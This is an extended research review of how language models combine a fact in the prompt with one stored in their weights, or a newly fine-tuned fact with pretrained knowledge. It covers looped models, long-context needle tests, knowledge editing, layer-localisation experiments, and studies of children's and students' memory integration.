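*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of looped models of ordinary size (1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters) that run their layers four times and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller one roughly matches the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on most tests. The paper's experiments with much smaller models suggest why. Looped models couldn't store more facts (the limit was about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping), but they learned to answer three-hop questions about stored facts from fewer examples.

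Looping requires extra computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimate that a 410-million-parameter model that loops four times predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. They cite earlier comparisons at equal computation in which looped models did worse on tests of stored knowledge and about as well or better on reasoning. Adding DiscoLoop's embedding feedback to a 440-million-parameter looped model raised its average score on seven general tests only from 49.3 to 50.5.

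Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, asked Ouro two-hop questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?", with the facts in the prompt. The larger version got 65.3% right after one pass through its layers and 99.5% after three. It answered nearly all one-hop questions correctly after one pass. The extra passes help it combine facts, but here it didn't have to recall them from its weights.

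A direct test would compare a large looped model with an ordinary model that had the same training, using questions about pairs of stored facts that the looped model demonstrably knows. None of these studies makes that comparison. GPT-6 Astra, reportedly a looped transformer, follows chains of stored facts much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. We would expect this if looping helps at scale, but the two models may differ in many other ways.

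## One fact in the prompt and the other in the weights

People who give a chatbot a document usually expect it to also use what it already knows. If the writer of a letter says she lives in Lyon, and a user asks which country she lives in, the model has to supply the fact that Lyon is in France. The difficulty of such a question should depend on which of the two facts is in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt says that Russ lives next to the Colosseum, and the question is which city he lives in. In this prompt-first order, the model reads the name of the bridge, the Colosseum, in the text. It then only has to look up the Colosseum's city in its weights, as it would for a one-hop question.

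Suppose the prompt is a hotel's guest list, with Yoko Ono in room 12 and fifty other guests in other rooms, and the question is which room John Lennon's widow is in. Nothing in the list links Lennon to room 12, so the model has to work in the weights-first order, recalling "Yoko Ono" from its weights before it can identify the relevant line.

Weights-first questions should be harder than prompt-first ones, because the model has to search the prompt for a name it has recalled, and its internal state for a recalled name often differs from its state when it reads that name. But they should be easier than questions that require recalling both facts, since attention can search the prompt from any layer after the recall. Most experiments test only one of the two orders, so the evidence for these predictions is indirect. Models do seem to handle the prompt-first order. Park and colleagues wrote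 questions about "addiplication" that defined the word in the prompt and relied on the weights for the arithmetic, and models with 3 billion parameters or more did well on them.

### Removing a passage the model already knows

In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) made weights-first questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions with two to four hops, each with up to 20 passages, most of them irrelevant. They removed the passage that stated the first fact and kept the one that stated the second. They also asked each first-hop question separately, without any passages, to check whether the model had that fact stored.

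The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered two-hop questions correctly.

| How the model answered | First fact not stored, all passages | Not stored, passage removed | First fact stored, all passages | Stored, passage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 26.0% | 20.8% | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| With written steps | 40.3% | 14.8% | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| After fine-tuning on MuSiQue | 63.9% | 36.2% | 57.5% | 52.2% |

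When the model had the first fact stored in its weights, removing the passage made almost no difference to its immediate answers. After fine-tuning, removing the passage lowered its score by 5 points, compared with 28 points when it didn't have the fact stored. So a fact in the weights can often replace a missing passage.

The scores after removal make combining the two facts look easier than it is. Even without the first fact in the prompt or the weights, the model got 20.8% right immediately and 36.2% after fine-tuning. The remaining passage contains the answer, and a model can often guess which name or date in it the question asks for. The difference between the two losses is therefore better evidence than the scores, but it is imperfect because when a model knows the first fact, the subject is probably better known, and the model may also know the second fact or the whole answer. Removing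 all the passages would have tested whether it did.

Writing out the steps helped least when the first fact was missing altogether. Accuracy was then lower than for immediate answers, perhaps because a model that can't write out the first step doesn't go on to guess the answer.

### The order of the passages

Huang and colleagues kept all the passages but changed their order. For models not fine-tuned on the task, this shifted accuracy by at most about 2 points, in no consistent direction. The effect was small even though a model reads from left to right, and so can use the first fact while reading the second only if the first comes earlier.

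Compared with the original arrangement, every fine-tuned model scored 1.0 to 3.7 points higher when the passages followed the order of the hops and 1.4 to 4.3 points lower when they were reversed. The training examples had no such order, so the models had not simply copied a preference from them. Huang and colleagues then let prompt tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 58.1% to 63.0%.

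The distance between the relevant passages had a more consistent effect. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B generally did worse as more irrelevant passages separated them, even though there were never more than five. Its accuracy also varied with the overall arrangement of the passages. Huang and colleagues shuffled the passages 20 times for each question and kept the answer from the arrangement in which the model's attention to any single passage was highest. This raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7% without changing the weights.

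### Finding a sentence by what it implies

A standard test of long prompts hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asks about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model can find it by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) removes this overlap. One of its needles puts a character called Yuki next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The text doesn't mention Dresden, so the model needs a fact stored in its weights, that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden.

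Modarressi and colleagues count only facts stored in the weights as hops. So their "one-hop" question about Dresden combines a fact from the prompt with one from the weights, and their "two-hop" question about Saxony adds a second fact from the weights.

A model could start from the question, recall Dresden's landmarks and search the text for them, but Dresden has many landmarks. It seems easier to recall the city while reading the needle. The model's state at "Semper Opera House" would then already include "Dresden", and the model would only need to match the question to it. A correct answer doesn't show which method the model used.

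The table gives scores by length of text. The GPT-4o scores come from Modarressi and colleagues, and the others come from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), which tested two small open models.

| Length in tokens | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.7% | 36.7% | 30.6% |
| 8,000 | 89.2% | 32.9% | 19.4% |
| 16,000 | 81.6% | 27.2% | 10.3% |
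| 32,000 | 69.7% | 17.2% | 4.0% |

GPT-4o scored 99.3% in very short texts, so it had the stored facts and could combine them with the needle. A longer text doesn't remove anything from the weights, so the decline in longer texts must come from the search for the needle. In support of this, Modarressi and colleagues found that models did far better in long texts when the question shared words with the needle.

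Results from small models support the same conclusion. On a more ordinary reading test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.4% at 4,000 tokens and 77.0% at 32,000, so long texts alone don't make it fail. The 2026 paper's method uses the question to adjust how the model encodes the positions of words. This adds no knowledge, but it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the Dresden type of question from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens. Some of the remaining failures could be due to facts this model never learned.

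Modarressi and colleagues also found that models had more trouble when the needle named the landmark before the character, as in "The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives". This is probably because the model computes each token's state from only that token and the text before it. If "Yuki" comes first, the state at "Semper Opera House" can include both the city and the person, so a single match gives the answer. If "Yuki" comes last, that state can't include the name, and the model needs another step to find it.

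### Newer models and much longer texts

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, gave newer models texts of up to a million characters (more than 200,000 tokens). The needles, taken from the same benchmark, stated that someone was vegan or lactose intolerant. One question was who can't eat fish-based meals, which takes one stored fact (vegans don't eat fish). Another was who can't eat brandade, which also requires knowing that brandade contains fish. The models had to give only the answer. Each figure is based on 16 cases, so one answer changes it by about 6 points.

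| Model | One stored fact, 10,000 characters | One stored fact, longest text | Two stored facts, 10,000 characters | Two stored facts, longest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 56% | 88% | 50% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 50% | 63% | 25% |

The longest text was a million characters for every model except Sonnet 4.5, which could take only 700,000.

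All five models combined one stored fact with the needle perfectly in a short text, but they failed in different ways when the text was longer or they needed a second stored fact. Gemini 3 Flash had trouble with the second stored fact at every length, but a longer text didn't make it worse. GPT-4.1 had trouble only with longer texts, and GLM-5.2 had trouble with both longer texts and the second stored fact.

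GPT-5's near-perfect scores aren't evidence of latent composition, because it is a reasoning model and telling it to print only the answer doesn't stop it from reasoning first. Reasoning alone doesn't guarantee high scores, however. On the brandade type of question, the older reasoning model o3-mini fell from 69% at 10,000 characters to 13% at 700,000.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested two-hop questions with both facts in the prompt. For example, one prompt included the facts that Himalaya Inc. launched FitBand and that it is based in Mumbai, and the model had to answer which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash got at least 98% right at every text length, and Sonnet 4.5 got between 93% and 100%. On questions like the brandade one, Sonnet 4.5 got only 38% to 69% in texts of 200,000 characters or more. The location of the facts isn't the only cause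 of this difference, because the FitBand question also repeats the word "Mumbai" and the surrounding sentences were unlike the relevant ones.

Banerjee and colleagues made a closer comparison by keeping the brandade question and adding the missing fact to the text. Their added sentence reads "Then {CHAR} mentioned that Brandade is a fish-based dish made with salted cod", with a character's name in place of {CHAR}. If this is the same character who is vegan, as the template suggests, a model can answer by finding "Brandade" in the text and giving the name next to it. The citations that models gave with their answers fit this suspicion in some cases. o3-mini cited the added sentence 88.4% of the time but the sentence about the vegan only 54.9% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. So a high score here doesn't show that supplying the second fact made the reasoning easier.

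Letting the models write up to three sentences of reasoning is a cleaner change, since the text and the question stay the same. With citations required in both cases, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 12.3 points on questions that took two stored facts and 2.2 points on questions that took one. Many models were already near 100% on the one-fact questions, so they had little room to improve. But we would also expect a larger gain on the two-fact questions if writing "brandade contains fish" turns a stored fact into text that the model can use.

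### Premises a model may not accept

In these tests, the prompt and the weights agree. When they conflict, a model can fail because it can't combine the two facts or because it doesn't accept the one in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 to assume that one event causes another, then answer a yes-or-no question about causes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with written explanations.

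| What the premise does | Example | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a stored fact | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds a new fact | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly better |
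| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, with GPT-5 near 100% | Higher than GPT-4o without it |

The questions about Timmy and the cacti both have the prompt-first order. The prompt states the bridge, and the model only has to recall that vegetables are healthy or that cacti grow in deserts. Combining the facts should be about equally hard in both questions, so the lower score on contradictory premises suggests that much of the difficulty comes from models not accepting those premises. GPT-5's results also support this explanation, because it could reason before answering, and so a limit on what a model can do in one forward pass can't explain its errors.

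Some of those errors may also be reasonable answers. The prompt asks whether one event "logically" causes another, and a careful person might hesitate to say that too much rain promotes cactus growth, regardless of the premise. A simple control would be to ask whether rain makes deserts expand. This would separate models that answer no, and so reject the premise, from models that answer yes but then fail to combine the facts in the cactus question.

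Contradicting what models had learned lowered accuracy much less in Banerjee and colleagues' test than in Yamin and colleagues'. Banerjee and colleagues put a false statement in the text, such as that falafel contains minced lamb, and told models to answer only from the text. Average accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 76.2% when the added statement was true. Part of this drop may be an artifact, because the false statements had no character's name next to the dish. Clear instructions to go by the text may have helped, but the two tests also used different questions and models.

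### Separating the two orders in a small model

Yamin and colleagues suspected that training for factual accuracy had made the commercial models reluctant to accept false premises. They therefore trained small transformers from scratch, using the data design of Wang and colleagues, until the models could combine stored facts they had never seen combined. Then they fine-tuned them on questions with a premise in the prompt, divided equally among three types:

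- The premise changes the first fact. "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" The model reads "Spain" and has to recall "Spanish".
- The premise changes the second fact. "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to recall that the tower is in Paris before it can tell that the premise matters.
- The premise is irrelevant. It moves New York to Canada, but the question is still which country the Eiffel Tower is in.

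(The small models worked with symbols, and these sentences are translations of the task.)

The models soon learned to repeat the last entity in the premise. This gives the right answer whenever the premise changes the second fact, because "Italy" is both in the premise and correct. High accuracy on those questions therefore doesn't show whether the model recalled Paris. Irrelevant premises reveal copying, because a model that copies will answer "Canada". The models never did well on these questions, even though a third of the fine-tuning examples had irrelevant premises.

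Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models could learn to combine a premise with stored facts but not to recognize when a premise was relevant. Recognizing relevance is a large part of answering a weights-first question, because the model has to recall the bridge and compare it with the premise. Copying lets the model skip both steps.

Fine-tuning had not simply damaged the stored facts, because the same models quickly learned to write out both steps of a two-hop question from memory, with 100% accuracy on test questions. When Yamin and colleagues mixed the premise questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy approached 100% even on the worst of the three types. Marking those questions with a special token made learning faster.

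So the small models relied too much on the prompt, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 relied too little on it when it contradicted facts stored in their weights. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to factuality training. This is plausible, but the models also differ greatly in size and amount of training text.

### When the prompt shows only which fact is wanted

A prompt can also show only what kind of fact to recall, while the fact itself is stored in the weights. After "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," the next word should be "Greece". The examples don't contain "Greece" or the word "country", so the model has to infer that each landmark is paired with its country and then recall the Parthenon's. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues call this contextual recall in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026).

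The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on invented texts about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. Each text described one subject. Strings of filler words before each attribute indicated its type, much as "is located in" indicates a place. The model learned to recall the attributes from these texts, but when a prompt listed only pairs, like the landmarks and countries, its accuracy was near zero.

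Fine-tuning on such lists for half of the subjects was enough to make the model succeed on the other half. Fine-tuning on lists that still had one to five filler words in each pair worked almost as well. These were too few to identify the attribute reliably, so the model had to rely on the other examples, and it could afterwards handle lists without any filler. It had already stored the facts about the held-out subjects, and fine-tuning taught it a new way to select among them.

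Vasudeva and colleagues show how this could work in a simpler model with one attention layer. One head raises the score of every attribute of the right type. Another lowers the score of every attribute that doesn't belong to the subject in question. For the Parthenon, this gives:

| Possible answer | Right type (country) | Doesn't belong to the Parthenon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +1 | 0 | 1 |
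| Italy | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The year the Parthenon was built | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The year the Colosseum was built | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Before fine-tuning, the first head gets the type from words such as "is located in". Afterwards, it can get the type from "Canada" and "Italy". The second head only has to attend to the right subject and needs no new facts. This also explains why fine-tuning on some of the subjects is enough. The fine-tuning examples have to cover the possible answers, such as the countries, but not every landmark, because many landmarks are in the same country.

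Unlike a two-hop question, this task doesn't require the model to recall an intermediate entity first. The model can identify the type and the subject in parallel and add the results, so one layer is enough. The model initially failed because it had never trained on text that compared several subjects, not because of layer order or the form of a recalled name. Ordinary web text contains many lists and tables that make such comparisons, so large language models may learn contextual recall without special fine-tuning.

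## A newly trained fact combined with one from pretraining

People who fine-tune a model on a company's records usually want it to combine the new facts with general knowledge. If the records place a supplier in Porto, the model should be able to tell which currency the supplier uses. Both facts are in the weights, but the model learned the supplier's location in a short round of fine-tuning and Porto's currency from vast amounts of ordinary text during pretraining.

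### Invented people and real things

Balesni and colleagues tested this case in the experiment that led them to drop the name "two-hop curse". They linked invented people to real things, as in "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked questions about those things, such as who created Nadia's favorite language (Martin Odersky). They wrote 17 sets of about 20 such facts and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each set, with no two-hop questions in the training. The test had 63 types of question, and the model had to answer immediately.

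The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If it lost nothing in joining them, it should have answered about 64% of the two-hop questions:

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

It answered about 20%, or less than a third of that. The results also varied a lot with the kind of thing linking the two facts.

Some of the 20% may be guesses. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* repeats the experiment with 18 sets and 1,380 questions, and gives the scores before any training, when a model can't know anything about the invented people.

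| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions, before training | 8% | 9% |
| Two-hop questions, after ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Two-hop questions, after training with the paper's method | 49% | 41% |
| Second hop alone, with the real thing named | 67% | 66% |

Fine-tuning raised Llama's score by 9 points, or over a hundred more right answers, so Llama probably did combine some of the facts. The original experiment also supports this, since its loss was well below the loss on shuffled answers. But Qwen gained only 2 points, so the evidence that models are "undeniably capable" of combining facts in this way is a modest effect in one small model.

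In the third row, matching the bridge to the model's state on reading "Scala" nearly tripled Llama's score without adding to what the model knows about Scala, which shows how much higher the score could have been with the knowledge it already had.

### Why new facts combine with old ones but not with each other

The same Llama model had stayed at chance when both facts were invented. Yet it could use Nadia's favorite language, which it had also learned in fine-tuning, so the failure does not seem to be because fine-tuning stores facts in a form the model can only repeat.

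Balesni and colleagues also considered whether differences in training explained the contrast. The couples experiment used 30 paraphrases of every fact, while the mixed experiment used none and went through its data 20 times at a lower learning rate. In preliminary experiments, none of these differences explained the contrast, and they left the question open.

Other differences remain. Each mixed set had about 20 new facts, while the couples experiment had 693 couples. In the mixed sets, the bridge was a familiar thing like Scala instead of a person who exists only in the fine-tuning data. Only the first hop was new, so the model never had to use a new fact as the second hop.

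### Which parts of a model store a new fact and which use it

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt had already tested new facts in both positions. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open 32-layer model, on facts about 20 invented people and 20 real cities.

- **New first hop:** The model learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and has to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese".
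- **New second hop:** The model learns "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and has to complete "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple is" with "John Doe".

The test ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave them, counting from 0, so guessing would put the right answer at 9.5 on average. After fine-tuning, the right answer's average rank was 0.00 when the newly trained fact was the first hop and 1.80 when it was the second. Ranking a set of possible answers is easier than producing the right one unaided, and the test covered only one kind of question for each position.

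Feng and colleagues use the term extractive structures for the parts of a model that together draw a conclusion from a new fact. They distinguish three roles and have a test for each:

- Informative components store the new fact. If the original model receives only their changed weights, it gives the right conclusion a higher probability.
- Upstream components work out what to look up, such as getting from Senso-ji Temple to Tokyo. Disabling them does more harm when the later layers have their fine-tuned weights than when they have their original ones.
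- Downstream components get from the recalled fact to the conclusion, such as from Tokyo to Japanese. They can do this with their original weights, as long as their input comes from the fine-tuned model.

So fine-tuning only has to supply the informative part, because pretraining has already supplied the other two. When the first hop was new, the early and middle MLP layers stored it at the words "John Doe", and later layers mapped Tokyo to Japanese at the end of the prompt. When the second hop was new, the early and middle layers found Tokyo, and the late layers had to store the new fact.

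Fine-tuning gives no signal about which hop a fact will later be used for. Feng and colleagues therefore updated only some of the layers and tested what the model could still do. The table gives the average rank of the right answer.

| Layers that could change | New first hop, the fact itself | New first hop, conclusion | New second hop, the fact itself | New second hop, conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
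| All 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly wherever it stored them, so testing recall would not have revealed which conclusions it could draw.

New second hops may be harder because training seems to store new facts mainly in the earlier layers when it can change all of them. In the table, new second hops worked better when training could change only the last 8 layers (0.50) than when it could change every layer (1.80). When Feng and colleagues trained all the layers and then restored the original weights of the first 24, the rank of the first-hop facts themselves rose to 5.10. Restoring the last 8 instead left it at 0.00.

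Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B behaved similarly, but with weaker effects. All three could use a new first hop at some learning rates, and all did worse with a new second hop. The learning rate mattered in OLMo too. At about three times the best rate, it learned the facts just as well but drew clearly worse conclusions from them.

### How pretraining could build the parts that use a fact

Feng and colleagues propose that a model acquires these parts when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. If the model has learned that someone lives in Tokyo and is then trained on a sentence stating which language the people there speak, it can memorize the sentence or learn to derive the answer from the stored fact. In the second case, what it learns will also work for facts it stores later.

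If this is right, a model should learn little from consequences that come before the facts. An experiment tested this by assigning an animal to each of the 20 cities and using two made-up verbs. Tokyo's animal was the tiger, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". OLMo was trained on both kinds of sentence for 80 people. It was then trained on only the "dax" sentences for 20 new people and tested on whether it could name their animals.

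The model did much better when the facts came before their consequences in training, or were mixed with them, than when all the consequences came first. It learned all the training sentences in every case. It had a little success even with the consequences first, so something else must also contribute.

In a second test, they isolated the changes to OLMo's weights from learning the consequences, after it already knew the facts. They added these changes to another copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same 80 people. In this copy, the animals that followed from the new cities had an average rank of 1.13, compared with 9.13 without the added changes, so the changes contained more than memorized pairs of people and animals. The animals that followed from the original cities had an average rank of 3.30, so the model had also memorized some pairs.

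The "wug" sentences state composed facts without naming the bridge. None of them were about the 20 new people, but they covered those people's cities. This fits the rule from the small models that the second fact must already have been used as a second hop.

### A possible solution to the puzzle

These results suggest why the example with Nadia and Scala differs from the one with Russ and Hay. Pretraining has already built the part of the model that maps Scala to its creator. Fine-tuning only has to make the earlier layers produce something close enough to "Scala", and it tends to store new facts in those layers anyway.

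Hay's birthplace is also a new fact, so the earlier layers probably store it too, and it is of little use there as a second hop.

This can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo did fairly well with new second hops when the bridge was Tokyo. The unfamiliar bridge probably makes things worse. Feng and colleagues did not test two new facts together, but their design could separate the two causes by teaching a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and that the mayor of Tokyo is Jane Roe, then asking for the mayor of John Doe's city. If the model succeeds, the unfamiliar bridge is the main cause of the trouble with Russ and Hay.

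The layer results also weaken earlier evidence. Balesni and colleagues tried to store invented facts in the order the model needs them by training the second facts in layers 12–24 of Llama's 32. In OLMo, facts stored in the first 24 layers were nearly useless as second hops. The Llama experiment may therefore have stored the second facts too early, though Llama may differ from OLMo, and the OLMo range also included layers below 12.

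### Changing one fact and asking for its consequences

Knowledge editing changes a fact that a model has already stored, without retraining the whole model. If an edit makes the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the model should also give Latvian as the official language of her country. Two sets of questions from 2023 test this. MQuAKE has questions of two to four hops, each in three wordings (*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, 2025). RippleEdits has six kinds of test, which cover both what should change after an edit and what should not (*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). The editing methods of the time could make a model state the new fact, but the model often failed on questions that depended on that fact.

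Stating the change in the prompt still works better than some current editing methods. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), retrieving the changed facts into the prompt scored 0.40 on MQuAKE with GPT-J, an old 6-billion-parameter model, and 0.44 with Qwen2.5-7B. The editing method AlphaEdit scored 0.14 and 0.17 with the same models. Most of the chains had only one changed fact, so even with that fact in the prompt, the model usually had to get the other facts from its weights.

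AlphaEdit's low scores come mostly from one kind of question. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* splits its results on two-hop questions according to which fact the edit changed.

| Changed fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop only | 58% | 30% | 39% |
| Second hop only | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Both hops | 10% | 2% | 2% |

AlphaEdit stores the new fact in early MLP layers, where the model processes the subject's name. When the edit changes the second hop, the new fact's subject is the bridge, which the question doesn't name. Feng and colleagues found the same asymmetry for facts in the first 24 layers.

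In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly varied which layer they edited. They used ROME, an older method that changes a single MLP layer, on the 28-layer GPT-J.

| Edited layer | New first hop, recalled when reworded | New first hop, two-hop question | New second hop, recalled when reworded | New second hop, two-hop question |
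|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

The model was much worse at recalling facts from layer 20 when a question used new wording, which accounts for part of the drop for first hops. For second hops, the two-hop score rose despite the weaker recall. As a share of the recall score, it rose from about 5% (3.9 / 79.7) to about 36% (10.0 / 28.1).

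He and colleagues then stored each fact in six layers at once. Accuracy with a new second hop rose to 39.8%, but some of that is probably spurious, because the model had become prone to giving the edited answer to any question, and that answer is correct when the edit changes the second hop. The model also gave the right answer for only 17% of similar facts that the edit should not have changed, compared with 76% after editing layer 5 alone.

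Any method can score well on questions that end with the new fact, because the answer is the word the model was trained to produce. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ordinary fine-tuning got 81–89% of these questions right. Questions that continue from the new fact to an old one are more informative. After an edit changed Lipnitskaya's country to Latvia, the fine-tuned model was asked for the official language of her country and answered "Latvia", repeating the edit. A model trained with another method, CaKE, answered "Russian", which was correct before the edit.

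On 213 questions of this kind, models edited with CaKE got only 27–34% right, even though CaKE's training data includes practice questions that another language model wrote for each edit. Models trained on multi-hop practice questions they wrote themselves got 34–38%. The unedited models got 51–54% on the same chains with the original facts. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 42% with CaKE and 61% with its original facts.

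The results on RippleEdits are similar. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B after editing it with AlphaEdit. The model stated the new fact 99.2% of the time, but scored only 43–63% on three measures of whether the consequences followed. The paper's own method raised these scores to 58–73%. All of the scores may be too high, because every method also received related facts to edit, including some consequences of the main edit. But the same model received all 839 edits, in batches of ten, and the accumulated damage may have lowered the scores.

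### Facts a model can recall but not build on

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) studies a different way a stored fact can be useless. It calls a fact active if it helps a model generalize when learning something new, and inert if the model can only recall it. The study is about statistical generalization, where the conclusion is only probable, rather than two-hop chaining, where the answer follows with certainty from two facts. For example, if a text describes someone who grew up in France and writes books in French, she is probably a native speaker of French.

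In one experiment, they gave each continent an arbitrary animal, such as the crab for Europe and the zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned models on sentences from an invented novel in which the emblem of Paris shows the crab, and tested whether a model would also give Munich the crab. This resembles a chain from Munich to Europe to the crab, but the training sentences never mentioned continents, so the model had to learn the pattern from examples, using what it already knew about which places belong together.

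They did this for 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned all of its training examples, but performance on new cases depended heavily on the relation. The best predictor of that performance was how easily a simple classifier could read the original answers from the model before fine-tuning. For continents, the classifier received a 16-number summary of the model's internal state at a place name and predicted the continent using only a weighted sum of those numbers for each possible answer. Its accuracy on places it had not trained on measures what Mehri and Schütze call linear readability.

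Within each model, success on new cases had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with linear readability, but only 0.63 to 0.74 with how well the model recalled the original facts. The correlation with linear readability was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples, and how often the names occur in a large collection of text. Using other kinds of words in place of animals, or assigning the animals differently, made almost no difference.

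The models' mistakes fit this too. A model that assigns the zebra to Munich is treating it as a place in Asia. The classifier's three most probable answers accounted for 21.5% of such mistakes, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled. The original model's three most probable answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% with shuffling.

Part of the high correlation is expected, because the classifier and the fine-tuned model have nearly the same task. Both have to learn from labeled examples which names go together and then sort new names, while recall requires no learning. The evidence is also only correlational. A stronger test would make the same facts easier or harder to read with a linear classifier and check whether the model's success on new cases changes as a result.

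## How well people combine facts learned at different times

People also have to combine facts they learned separately, which psychologists call memory integration. The tests most like two-hop questions come from Patricia Bauer of Emory University and her colleagues, who teach people two new facts at different times and then ask a question that requires both. They call a right answer self-derivation, because nobody taught the person the answer.

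### Dolphins and pods

Bauer and San Souci (2010), in *Going Beyond the Facts*, read short illustrated stories to fifteen 4-year-olds and fifteen 6-year-olds. In one story, a ladybug learns that dolphins live in groups called pods. In another, the same ladybug learns that dolphins communicate by clicking and squeaking. The children did other things for about 15 minutes between the two stories, and for another 15 minutes before the experimenter asked, "How does a pod talk?" The question doesn't mention dolphins, which link the two facts.

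A child might already know the answer or guess it, so each child heard both facts about one of three topics but only one fact about each of the other two. If children did as well after hearing one fact as after hearing both, their answers would not be evidence that they had combined the facts. The facts were real, but a pilot test had shown they were new to children of this age.

The experimenter asked open questions first. Children who didn't give the right answer then chose from three options.

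| | Age 4, both facts | Age 4, one fact | Age 6, both facts | Age 6, one fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 13% | 0% | 67% | 17% |
| Multiple choice, after failing the open question | 62% | 33% | 80% | 56% |

Multiple choice is easier because the child only has to recognize the answer, but a child can also get it right without combining any facts. Guessing is right 33% of the time, and a child who has heard only that dolphins click and squeak may pick that option because it sounds familiar. The open questions are therefore better evidence of whether children combine facts. The 80% in the table also represents only four children out of five.

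### From preschool to university

Bauer's review of this research, *We Know More Than We Ever Learned* (2021), gives typical scores on open questions of 13% at age 4, 50% at age 6 and 75% at age 8. Children can also combine facts outside the laboratory. In *Going beyond the lesson*, Esposito and Bauer tested 278 schoolchildren on facts from separate classroom lessons, and according to Bauer, those who did better also scored higher in reading comprehension and mathematics. People keep improving after childhood on a similar task with arbitrary pairs of objects and faces. In *Integrating across memory episodes*, Shing, Finke and colleagues (2019) found that young adults did better on this task than 12- and 13-year-olds.

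University students get a harder version of the test, so their scores can't be used to extend the children's trend. In *Young adults self-derive and retain new factual knowledge through memory integration*, Varga and Bauer (2017) showed students 60 sentences, one word at a time, with two to four other sentences between related facts. They told the students that the study was about memory for different subjects. The students read, for example, that a popular sculpture made from a urinal is called *Fountain* and, in a separate sentence, that Duchamp's best-known work is named *Fountain*. They then had to say what Duchamp's most popular work was made from.

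In the main experiment, 117 students answered 50% of the open questions correctly, with individual scores from 3% to 93%. An earlier experiment included the one-fact control, and its 31 students did much worse on the control questions.

Every sentence ended with the word that linked it to the other sentence in its pair. To get from Duchamp to the urinal, a student has to start from *Fountain* and recall something that came before it in the other sentence. A model fine-tuned on these sentences would probably fail at this because of the reversal curse, even if it could chain facts.

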